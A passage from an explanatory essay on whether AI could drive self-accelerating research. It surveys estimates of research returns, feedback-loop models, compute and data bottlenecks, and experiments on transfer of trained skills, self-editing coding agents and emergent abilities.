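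The figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff more recently reported a fourfold speed-up of their work. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, partly because staff very likely overestimate the speed-up and partly because research also needs chips, which do not increase when engineers work faster.

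Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop is currently too weak depends on a return to research of 1. If the return were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. The comparison is loose, because Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as part of research effort and Ho and Whitfill do not, but it shows that the calculation has little room for error.

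The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to be worth more over time, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

How much research effort an ECI point adds depends largely on how well benchmark gains transfer to research. Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" for this term. They would like companies to measure it with randomised trials, and to publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

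### Gains that survive, and the time they take

Yudkowsky and Soares compared AI's possible threshold to a nuclear chain reaction. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives the comparison a formula. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

*R* = χ*a*/σ.

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing and integration into the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1, and shrink if it is below 1.

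Poor transfer could lower both *a* and χ. An AI that writes ten times as much code but picks unpromising projects may contribute little to its successor. People can remain closely involved without making χ low if they check and integrate the AI's work efficiently.

Burtsev shows that progress can be fast even when the loop isn't self-amplifying. In his basic model, a company that hires more people or buys more chips moves faster without changing *R*. A company just above the threshold might look the same as one making ordinary progress. He also finds that several companies could each have an *R* below 1 and still form a self-amplifying group, if improvements spread easily between them. Measuring one company's loop could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

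He runs scenarios with invented parameters to compare these possibilities. In one, *R* never reaches 1, but far superhuman AI still arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. In another, strong feedback cuts the time between broadly competent AI and far superhuman AI from 72 years to less than six months. He doesn't offer either as a forecast.

Growth also depends on how long each cycle takes, which Ord (2026) calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In the standard equations, improvements feed back continuously, so *A* becomes infinite in a finite time whenever *r* is above 1. (Ord uses *r* for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β.) A real AI system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help with the next one. Ord proves that if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, *A* never becomes infinite in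 a finite time, however large each improvement is.

In an old model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and the faster computers let them double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. The computers would reach infinite speed after four years, but only if an unlimited number of doublings fit into the last few moments.

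Ord thinks a more plausible path has several phases. AI first shortens the generation time, which speeds up growth. When the generation time can't fall any further, growth continues at a fast but steady percentage rate, then levels off near some ceiling. This kind of takeoff could still be very fast, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

The time it takes to train a new model also casts doubt on the 17-month calculation. By the ninth doubling, software quality would be doubling about every two weeks, but Chan and colleagues report that a large training run can take three months or more. Six doublings would have to happen during one such run, so each new model would need to be 64 times better than the last by this measure. Companies could avoid this by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by making training much shorter.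 Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far either approach can go.

The effective limit on efficiency is equally uncertain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation before it reaches that limit. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, this would be 6 to 16 years' worth of progress.

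Ord also warns that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because weak returns can strengthen later and strong returns can fade. He would still count a measurement above or below the threshold as some evidence. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% is evidence of this limited kind.

### Computing power, data and other bottlenecks

Chan and colleagues discuss four kinds of friction: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. AI workers are unlikely to be in short supply. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems, OpenAI's daily output would be enough for the work of about 20 million full-time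 researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million.

Those researchers would all want chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way. Small ones can mislead, but researchers already predict some results of large runs from very small ones.

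The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* shows how much a strict bottleneck would limit software progress. Economists often use a parameter ρ (rho) to describe how far one input can replace another. It is negative when production requires both inputs. With ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. If labour and computing power have equal weight, the ceiling is (½)^(1/ρ) = 2⁵ = 32. Progress would eventually stop accelerating, but by then a year's progress at the original pace would take less than two weeks.

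Extra chips could relax this limit. Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data. This loop is slower than the software loop because companies have to build data centres and power supplies. Local opposition can also stop these projects. At least 20 American data-centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026.

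Chan and colleagues connect the shortage of data to transfer. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for an AI that surpasses them. In mathematics and coding, companies have therefore turned to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Chan and colleagues write that "the key question is how widely this approach generalizes". They think AI research is a favourable case because agents can quickly test whether a change speeds up their own progress, while biology may depend on slower and more expensive experiments. Even in AI research, agents would still have to judge which changes to test.

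Hard-to-automate tasks could also limit a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues give "lack of taste" as a reason why AI might help with only some parts of research, and they show how this could produce a growth spurt that soon ends. Suppose a model needs two processes, and AI improves the efficiency of only the second. If their computing costs add up, overall efficiency *A* is given by

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

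If the two processes initially cost the same, making the second one free only doubles overall efficiency. Progress then stalls unless AI can improve the first process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with designing new network architectures. Rapid progress on gradable work could therefore come just before a slowdown. Chan and colleagues respond that automation might spread to the remaining tasks fast enough to keep growth going. They cite a model of software and hardware research in which this happens, but say they lack data on which tasks will stay difficult.

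### How a small amount of transfer changes the forecast

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how much can depend on transfer. Suppose 70% of the time in a research project goes on gradable work and 30% on judgement. AI makes the gradable work *a* times faster. A fraction *t* of that gain transfers to judgement, which becomes

*b* = 1 + *t*(*a* − 1)

times faster. At *t* = 0, judgement stays at human speed, and at *t* = 1 it speeds up as much as the gradable work. (Here *t* is a fraction of a speed-up, not a difference between test scores.) By Amdahl's law, the speed-up of the whole project is

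1 / (0.7/*a* + 0.3/*b*).

| Transfer *t* | Project speed-up if gradable work is 10 times faster | Project speed-up if gradable work is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 77 |

If AI makes gradable work 10 times faster, a forecaster who assumes no transfer when the true value of *t* is 0.1 predicts a speed-up of 2.7 instead of 4.4. If it makes gradable work 100 times faster, the same mistake gives 3.3 instead of 29. The better AI gets at gradable work, the more the forecast depends on a small and uncertain *t*. Better coding tests would not help the forecaster, because they measure *a*, which is constant within each column.

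The formula leaves out computing power and waiting time, among other things that matter in practice. A team that works 29 times faster needs many more chips, or much smaller experiments. It also has to wait for training runs. Suppose these take up 10% of the original project and AI cannot shorten them, while the other 90% divides as before. With gradable work 100 times faster and *t* = 0.1, the speed-up falls from 29 to 7.6. At *t* = 0 it is 2.7, so transfer still matters, but much less than before.

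The shares of work would also change. In the 29-fold case, judgement takes up about 80% of the remaining time. A team with enough chips might replace some of that judgement with quick engineering by testing a dozen ideas instead of debating which one to test. Or it might produce so many results that interpreting them took longer than before. The formula also measures judgement only by the time it takes, so a system that chose bad experiments very quickly would count as a large speed-up even if it wasted most of the work that followed.

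### What the estimates of r measure

A software-driven acceleration only requires AI to have the abilities that improve AI software. Cunningham and colleagues separate these "narrow" abilities from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and their condition for accelerating software does not include the broad ones. Software could therefore improve ever faster while AI made slow progress in messier work, much as Reed predicts. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress, for example if a system built to raise benchmark scores discovered a way for AI to learn new tasks from very few examples.

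Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computing power might leave today's kind of AI no better than people at tasks whose results can't be cleanly rated, because performance may level off without verifiable rewards. He also argues that some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. The average time a system works between mistakes becomes infinite when it gets every task of a certain kind right, even if it does badly at other tasks.

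The estimates of *r* have this limitation too. They come from three subfields, where progress was measured by how much less computing power it took to train a system to a given level. A value above 1 is evidence that research effort has been productive by that measure. Using it to forecast general ability assumes that gains on the measured tasks carry over to research judgement and to work outside AI research, and the historical estimates cannot show whether they do.

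## Experiments on whether trained skills carry over

Experiments, unlike historical estimates, can test transfer directly. Researchers have looked for transfer between academic subjects, from simple games to mathematics, and from one self-improvement project to another.

### From mathematics and code to other subjects

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how far the benefits of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards carry over to other subjects. The first compared 18 openly released models, whose makers had disclosed the training data, before and after the reinforcement learning. Its 16 tests covered mathematics, coding and knowledge-intensive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in the others.

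Individual models varied widely around these averages. Outside the training subjects, results ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, and 12 of the 18 models got worse. The average is below zero because three models each lost more than 23 points. The other 15 gained 1.3 points on average, though the median of all 18 is still a loss of about 2.5. Eight models got worse even in the subjects they had trained on, so they had no gain to carry over.

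Some of these changes may have little to do with reasoning. Fino1-8B, a model trained on finance, fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about medical papers. Random guessing would score far higher than 3%, so the model probably failed, both before and after the training, to put its answers in a form that the grading program recognised.

The second study controls for differences between companies' methods. Hu and colleagues started from one small model with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They trained three copies with the same settings, one on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 coding problems and one on 40,000 knowledge-intensive questions. No copy improved significantly across the subjects it had not trained on. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points elsewhere.

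Skills carried over between mathematics and coding in both directions. Among the released models, those trained only on code gained 9.5 points in coding and 15.4 in mathematics, while those trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in coding. Neither kind of training helped with medicine, law or finance, where models trained on mathematics, code or both lost 0.3 points on average. By contrast, the copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions got significantly better at mathematics, although, oddly, it got worse at knowledge-intensive questions.

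Hu and colleagues conclude that skills carry over when two subjects need similar reasoning. Mathematics and code require exact logical steps, whereas a legal or financial question may require weighing conflicting evidence. Research judgement looks more like the legal question, so training on code may do little to improve it. However, a legal test also requires knowledge of the law, which practice at mathematics can't supply, so the models may have lacked that knowledge rather than judgement.

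Hu and colleagues also tried a different training algorithm, which made little difference, and longer training, which widened the gap between the trained subject and the others until the gap levelled off. When they trained another small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on mathematics, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points in other subjects, both statistically significant. The second gain is small but still positive transfer. Hu and colleagues count the result as further evidence of weak transfer because the gap between the two gains was about as large as before.

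Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found more transfer with a larger model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct final answers, while supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate correct worked solutions written by a stronger model.

| Test | Before training (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After imitation (%) |
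|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Health-care questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Both methods taught the model a good deal of mathematics, but only imitation damaged its other skills. Huan and colleagues found the same tendency when they compared more than 20 released models. They also found that reinforcement learning changed the insides of their own models much less than imitation did. It mainly altered how often the model used logical connectives such as "but" and "so", while imitation also altered its use of many words irrelevant to the task. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens the model's own attempts, whereas imitation trains it to write like another model.

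Mathematical skill probably did not cause the jump in planning, which is the largest in the table and would matter most for research. In another run, the model imitated shorter solutions without extended reasoning. Its mathematics average rose only from 27.7% to 32.3%, yet its planning score reached 69.3%, the highest of all. The original model had been through little besides pretraining, so almost any further training may have taught it to present its answers properly.

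This one test also distorts the measure that Huan and colleagues use to summarise transfer. Their transferability index is

100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics),

where a relative gain is the change in a score divided by the original score. Because the planning score started so low, it supplies about 87% of the relative gain on other reasoning tasks after reinforcement learning. The index also rewards a model for learning little mathematics, since the gain in mathematics is the denominator. The run with the shorter solutions scores 741.5, compared with 79.6 for reinforcement learning.

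The raw scores are a better guide. Excluding the planning test, reinforcement learning on mathematics still raised the other three reasoning scores by an average of 9.5 points. Most of the gain was in science and coding, and the health-care score rose by only 2.6 points, so the two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. The studies also started with different models. The small model that Hu and colleagues trained had already learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model, so reinforcement learning had less to add.

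### From games to mathematics

Games are a more demanding test of transfer because they contain no exam questions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had language models play noughts and crosses, a miniature form of poker and a simple negotiation game against themselves. Training made the winner's reasoning and moves more likely. Because the opponent improved along with the model, the model kept winning about half its games and always had something to learn.

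After 400 steps of reinforcement learning on games, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%. A model trained to imitate 25,000 of a stronger player's games reached only 39.7%, which is consistent with the finding that reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation.

Liu and colleagues suggest that playing the games teaches the models habits that also help in mathematics. They had another AI model classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, presumably because fewer mathematics problems call for it. The habits became more common during training, but this doesn't prove that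 they caused the higher scores.

How much a model gained depended heavily on its earlier training. Three models that had only been pretrained gained 8 to 10.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and a model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model gained 1.4. Ordinary training therefore seems to teach much of what the games taught. Companies' best models have had plenty of ordinary training, so the smaller gains are more relevant to them.

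Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions and could also interpret images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained it on the arcade game Snake and on a puzzle about how far an object has turned, with 36,000 examples of each. Its scores changed as follows:

| Test | Before (%) | After both games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with images | 47.7 | 50.6 |
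| Geometry | 44.8 | 57.1 |
| Arithmetic about scenes of 3D blocks | 54.9 | 81.7 |
| University-level questions in many subjects | 45.7 | 47.7 |

Each game helped most with questions that resembled it. Snake, which takes place on a grid, helped more with questions about coordinates, while the rotation puzzle helped more with questions about angles and lengths. This fits the pattern that Hu and colleagues found between subjects.

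The gain in mathematics was small and depended partly on advice in the Snake instructions about how to think, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. Someone who knew what mathematics requires had in effect helped to choose what the game would teach. Training with this advice raised the mathematics score to 49.4%, but without it the score reached only 48.0%, barely above the starting point.

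The gain on block scenes was more robust. It remained without the advice, and the model still scored 80.1% when it trained on written descriptions of Snake and never saw the board, a result that better visual perception cannot explain. The model may have picked up a general habit, such as reasoning for longer before it answers, but that is still far from an ability to plan research.

### Gains from random rewards

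All of these results depend on the assumption that a higher score reflects something the model learned from the training tasks. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that this assumption can fail badly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular model for such experiments, on mathematics problems for 300 steps, and repeated the training with different rewards, including some that were useless or wrong. They tested each version on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

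| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Giving rewards at random produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, even though random rewards contain no information about mathematics. The result did not hold for most other models. Useless rewards generally left Llama and OLMo models no better, and sometimes worse.

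Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's unusual tendency to write its reasoning as computer code, which it had no means of running. Before the training, it did this in about 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After the training, whatever the reward, it used code in around 90% of answers or more. The model had probably learned to do this during pretraining, and the extra training made it do so more consistently.

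Simple arithmetic suggests that this is not the whole explanation. The original score was

(0.65 × 60.9) + (0.35 × 28.0) = 49.4%.

If the model had used code every time and been as accurate as before, it would have scored 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The coin toss produced a gain of 21.4 points, so almost half of that gain must have come from something else, such as more accurate answers with or without code.

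In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards can strengthen a habit. The training algorithm limits how far one update can change the probability of each word, which keeps the random pushes up and down from cancelling out. Suppose, to simplify, that no probability may rise by more than a fifth. A word with a probability of 1% can then rise only to 1.2%, while a word at 90% never meets its limit of 108%, because no probability can exceed 100%. The limit therefore holds back rare words more than common ones, so training on random rewards tends to reinforce whatever the model was already likely to produce.

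Others think the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that when researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that useless rewards push the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. This would explain why useless rewards raised scores by at most 4.5 points on a 2025 mathematics competition whose questions came out after the model's pretraining.

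Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), question formatting can substantially reduce the original model's score, so some of the later improvement only makes up for that. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results to show where they were too low. They argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat a well-chosen prompt, which requires no further training.

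The dispute is still open. *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that the limit on updates has too small an effect to explain the gains, and that some other models improve too. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), random rewards mainly changed how varied the model's outputs were. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also replaces the questions with random fragments of text. Results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the gibberish. On this account, the instruction brings out useful behaviour that the model already has, and some of the random updates then reinforce it.

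All this makes apparent transfer hard to interpret. When training on task *A* raises the score on task *B*, the model may have learned something from *A* that helps with *B*. It may also have begun to use an old skill more often, recalled answers it had memorised, or learned to put its answers in the right format. A useful check is to repeat the training with random rewards and subtract:

gain that depends on the reward = (score on *B* after correct rewards) − (score on *B* after random rewards).

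For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 this is 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points, about a quarter of the apparent gain.

The game experiments are stronger evidence that skills carry over, because random rewards cannot explain their results. Xie and colleagues trained a version of their model on Snake with random moves marked as correct. Its average on mathematics, geometry and block scenes was 49.4%, compared with 49.1% before training and 62.3% after training with correct moves, so nearly all of the gain depended on learning the game. Liu and colleagues also found that playing against a random opponent did not improve reasoning. Still, correct rewards might have brought out an existing skill more effectively than random ones, without creating a new one.

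For recursive self-improvement, whether training draws out existing abilities or creates new ones matters mainly in the long run. If models have already absorbed some research judgement from the papers they read in pretraining, drawing it out would be valuable. But the gains from such training end once a model uses its best habits in every answer. Steady improvement over many generations would need training that creates new abilities.

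### Agents that rewrite their own code

Researchers have also tested transfer by letting an AI agent edit its own program and checking whether it gets better at editing as well as at its task. The agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that determines what to ask the model, which tools to provide and how to check the results. In these experiments, only that code changes, while the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) stay fixed.

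The Gödel Machine is a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests and borrows from evolution. The system works in a loop:

1. It starts an archive containing a single coding agent.
2. It selects a parent from the archive.
3. A fixed routine, written by people, examines the parent's code and past results and writes an instruction about what to improve.
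4. The parent follows the instruction and edits a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
5. The child attempts a set of coding tasks and receives a score.
6. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, and the system returns to step 2.

The archive keeps earlier agents as possible starting points because an agent with a mediocre score may contain an idea that proves useful several generations later.

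The machine is best known for raising its score on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, from 20% to 50%. Its developers report that the changes also helped with other language models and in other programming languages. On Polyglot, a coding test in several languages, its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks that guided the search. On the full test, where most tasks were new, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so about two thirds of the gain carried over to a broader set of similar tasks.

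The design makes the strong assumption that the skills for solving the test tasks are also the skills for improving the agent. Some of the same researchers point this out in a follow-up paper, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The assumption is reasonable for coding, because an agent improves itself by writing code. It would fail for poetry, since an agent that wrote better poems would not necessarily be better at editing its own program. Even in coding, the assumption covers only part of the work, because the fixed routine in step 3 decides what to improve and does not get better at this.

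A successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine relies less on this assumption. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. An agent's own score would be enough if the best coders were always the best self-improvers. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes a theorem that, under reasonable assumptions, knowing this measure perfectly would be enough to imitate the original Gödel Machine. In practice, the system has to estimate the measure from a limited number of descendants.

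Zhang and colleagues removed the assumption by making the improvement routine editable. Their "hyperagent" is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that proposes changes, and it can rewrite both. On Polyglot it did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full test. They then tried it on two tasks outside ordinary coding:

- **Reviewing papers.** The agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it.
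- **Designing rewards for a robot.** The agent writes the reward that a simulated four-legged robot learns from. It practises on rewards for walking forward, and the final test asks for one that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible.

After 100 rounds, the hyperagent predicted 71% of conference decisions correctly, and its robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. The original Darwin Gödel Machine typically scored zero on both tasks. When Zhang and colleagues adapted its fixed routine to each task by hand, it reached 59% and 0.348. These scores were not significantly worse than those of the hyperagent, which did not need to be adapted by hand.

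Reviewing papers is the closest of these tasks to research judgement. The improvement was smaller than it looks, because the original agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. If about half the papers were accepted, random guessing would score about 50%, and an existing AI reviewer scores 63%. Zhang and colleagues stress that the task tests agreement with human decisions, not the quality of a review.

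To test whether skill at improving carries over, researchers moved hyperagents that had worked on papers and robots to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They kept the improving part fixed, let it produce up to 50 new versions of the grader, and measured how much the best one gained. They also moved each part of the hyperagents separately.

| Part moved to the new task | Median gain in grading accuracy (points) |
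|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only the part that solves tasks | 10 |
| Only the part that makes improvements | 62 |
| Both | 63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the part that makes improvements. The same test with agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain, which suggests that they had become better at their tasks but not at making improvements.

The hyperagents had given themselves tools, which they used to record how each version scored, why a change might have failed and what to try next. In one note, they observed that the most accurate paper reviewer so far was too harsh and that another was more balanced, and proposed combining the two. Interpreting results and choosing the next experiment are parts of research judgement, though the hyperagents did this only on a small scale and with a score to aim for. The underlying language model may also have already learned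 in pretraining that keeping good records helps.

The gain of 63 points overstates what carried over, because these graders also scored zero at first for using the wrong format. In a longer test, Zhang and colleagues let both parts keep changing for 200 rounds. Experienced hyperagents reached 64% and new ones reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience with papers and robots helped the hyperagents improve faster at first, but did not clearly raise their final score. An experienced hyperagent that started from a good grader written by people raised accuracy on the full set of problems from 56.1% to 60.1%.

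*Hyperagents* is still an example of the improver itself improving, which Wen's survey treats as essential to recursive self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues say their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". People chose the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the method of selecting parents. The language model's weights were also fixed, which limits how good the agent can become. A company using this method would still have to train a better model to get past that limit.

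### What these experiments leave untested

The controlled training experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion adjustable numbers, which are small by the standards of leading companies. Hu and colleagues found that, within the same model family, gains in the trained subjects grew faster with model size than gains elsewhere. Their largest model had only 32 billion adjustable numbers, so the trend may not continue to much larger models, which may transfer skills better because they have more knowledge for training to build on. *Hyperagents* used commercial models but did not train them.

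The training was also short and narrow. Shao and colleagues trained for 300 steps, Liu and colleagues for 400, and Hu and colleagues went through each set of 40,000 problems once in their main runs. AI companies train for far longer and on far more varied tasks, so these experiments hardly test the optimists' hope that variety will produce general skills. The game studies offer a little support for that hope. In *SPIRAL*, training on three games instead of poker alone added 1.1 points for the same number of steps. Adding the rotation puzzle to Snake raised the mathematics score by 1.2 points, but also doubled the number of examples.

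A computer can check the answers in all of the tests. Even paper review, which requires subjective judgement, can be graded against the conference's decision. The experiments therefore measure transfer from one gradable task to another, which is easier to achieve than the transfer that fully autonomous research would need. None of them tests whether a model can choose a worthwhile question or abandon a poor one, which would require something closer to a whole research project.

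They do show that the amount of transfer is hard to predict from the subject of the training. Three of the released models that Hu and colleagues compared were trained on mathematics from the same starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Outside mathematics, one gained 1.7 points, one lost 0.3 and one lost 1.3. Knowing only the starting model and the subject was therefore not enough to predict whether the training would help or harm the model's other skills.

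## Whether new abilities can be predicted

Companies can measure how far a skill has carried over only after they have paid for the training. Predicting when models will be able to direct research therefore requires forecasting what the next round of training will teach them. People have tried to forecast this from model size, the first part of a training run, experiments on other models and expert surveys.

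### Abilities that appear abruptly

Language models generally improve as companies give them more adjustable numbers, more text and more computing power. On some tasks, though, they seem to learn nothing for a long time and then improve quickly. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it just by extending the smaller models' scores.

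Arithmetic is a standard example of an ability that appears suddenly as models get larger. On a test of short calculations, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion adjustable numbers scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at that size. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose sharply only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues stress that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better training data can lower it.

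GPT-3 also did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the network's design or its training objective, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change of design, using about eight times as much computing power, which suggests that even GPT-3's developers had misjudged what it lacked.

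A training method can also fail in small models and work in larger ones. In one study that Wei and colleagues describe, training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models with a different design. The controlled experiments on transfer also used small models, so a disappointing result there doesn't rule out a benefit in a model a hundred times larger.

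### How the choice of measure can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a task has *L* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent of each other,

chance of success = *p*^*L*.

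For a task with 20 steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of mistakes | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

The model makes steadily fewer mistakes, but its success rate rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. If researchers gave the first model 50 such tasks, it would probably fail all 50, and they might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

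Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, the jump became a gradual improvement. They also kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, and found that even the smallest models got some answers right. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two ways of scoring, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

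Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models assigned higher probability to the right answers as they grew, even while their accuracy was still close to chance. But this did not let them predict the size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

A smoother measure can also reflect something other than the ability being tested. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this objection to the Brier score, a measure of squared error that Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. Lower scores are better. If questions have four options and each is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its confidence in the first option scores 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. The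 paper also reports that some abilities still emerge abruptly under continuous measures.

Average scores can also hide progress. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, they at first got better at the easy questions and worse at the hard ones, then the pattern reversed. The two trends cancelled out, so the average stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began to rise again. By tracking the groups separately, Wu and Lo could estimate the scale at which the average would start to rise sharply.

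Some jumps can be predicted by tracking the right quantity, but they still matter in practice, because an agent that completes 67% of its projects is far more useful to a company than one that completes 1%. Real projects also tolerate more errors than the formula allows, since a good researcher catches mistakes and goes back to fix them. To predict jumps in research judgement the same way, a forecaster would need some equivalent of accuracy per step, and there is no generally accepted one.

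### From model size to results on particular tasks

Pretraining itself is fairly predictable. A model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text, follows what researchers call a scaling law. The most widely used version is

loss = *e* + *g*/*N*^*m* + *h*/*D*^*n*.

*N* is how many adjustable numbers the model has, and *D* is the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the other quantities from small models and use the formula to predict the loss of a large one. As *N* and *D* grow, the two fractions shrink and the loss approaches *e*.

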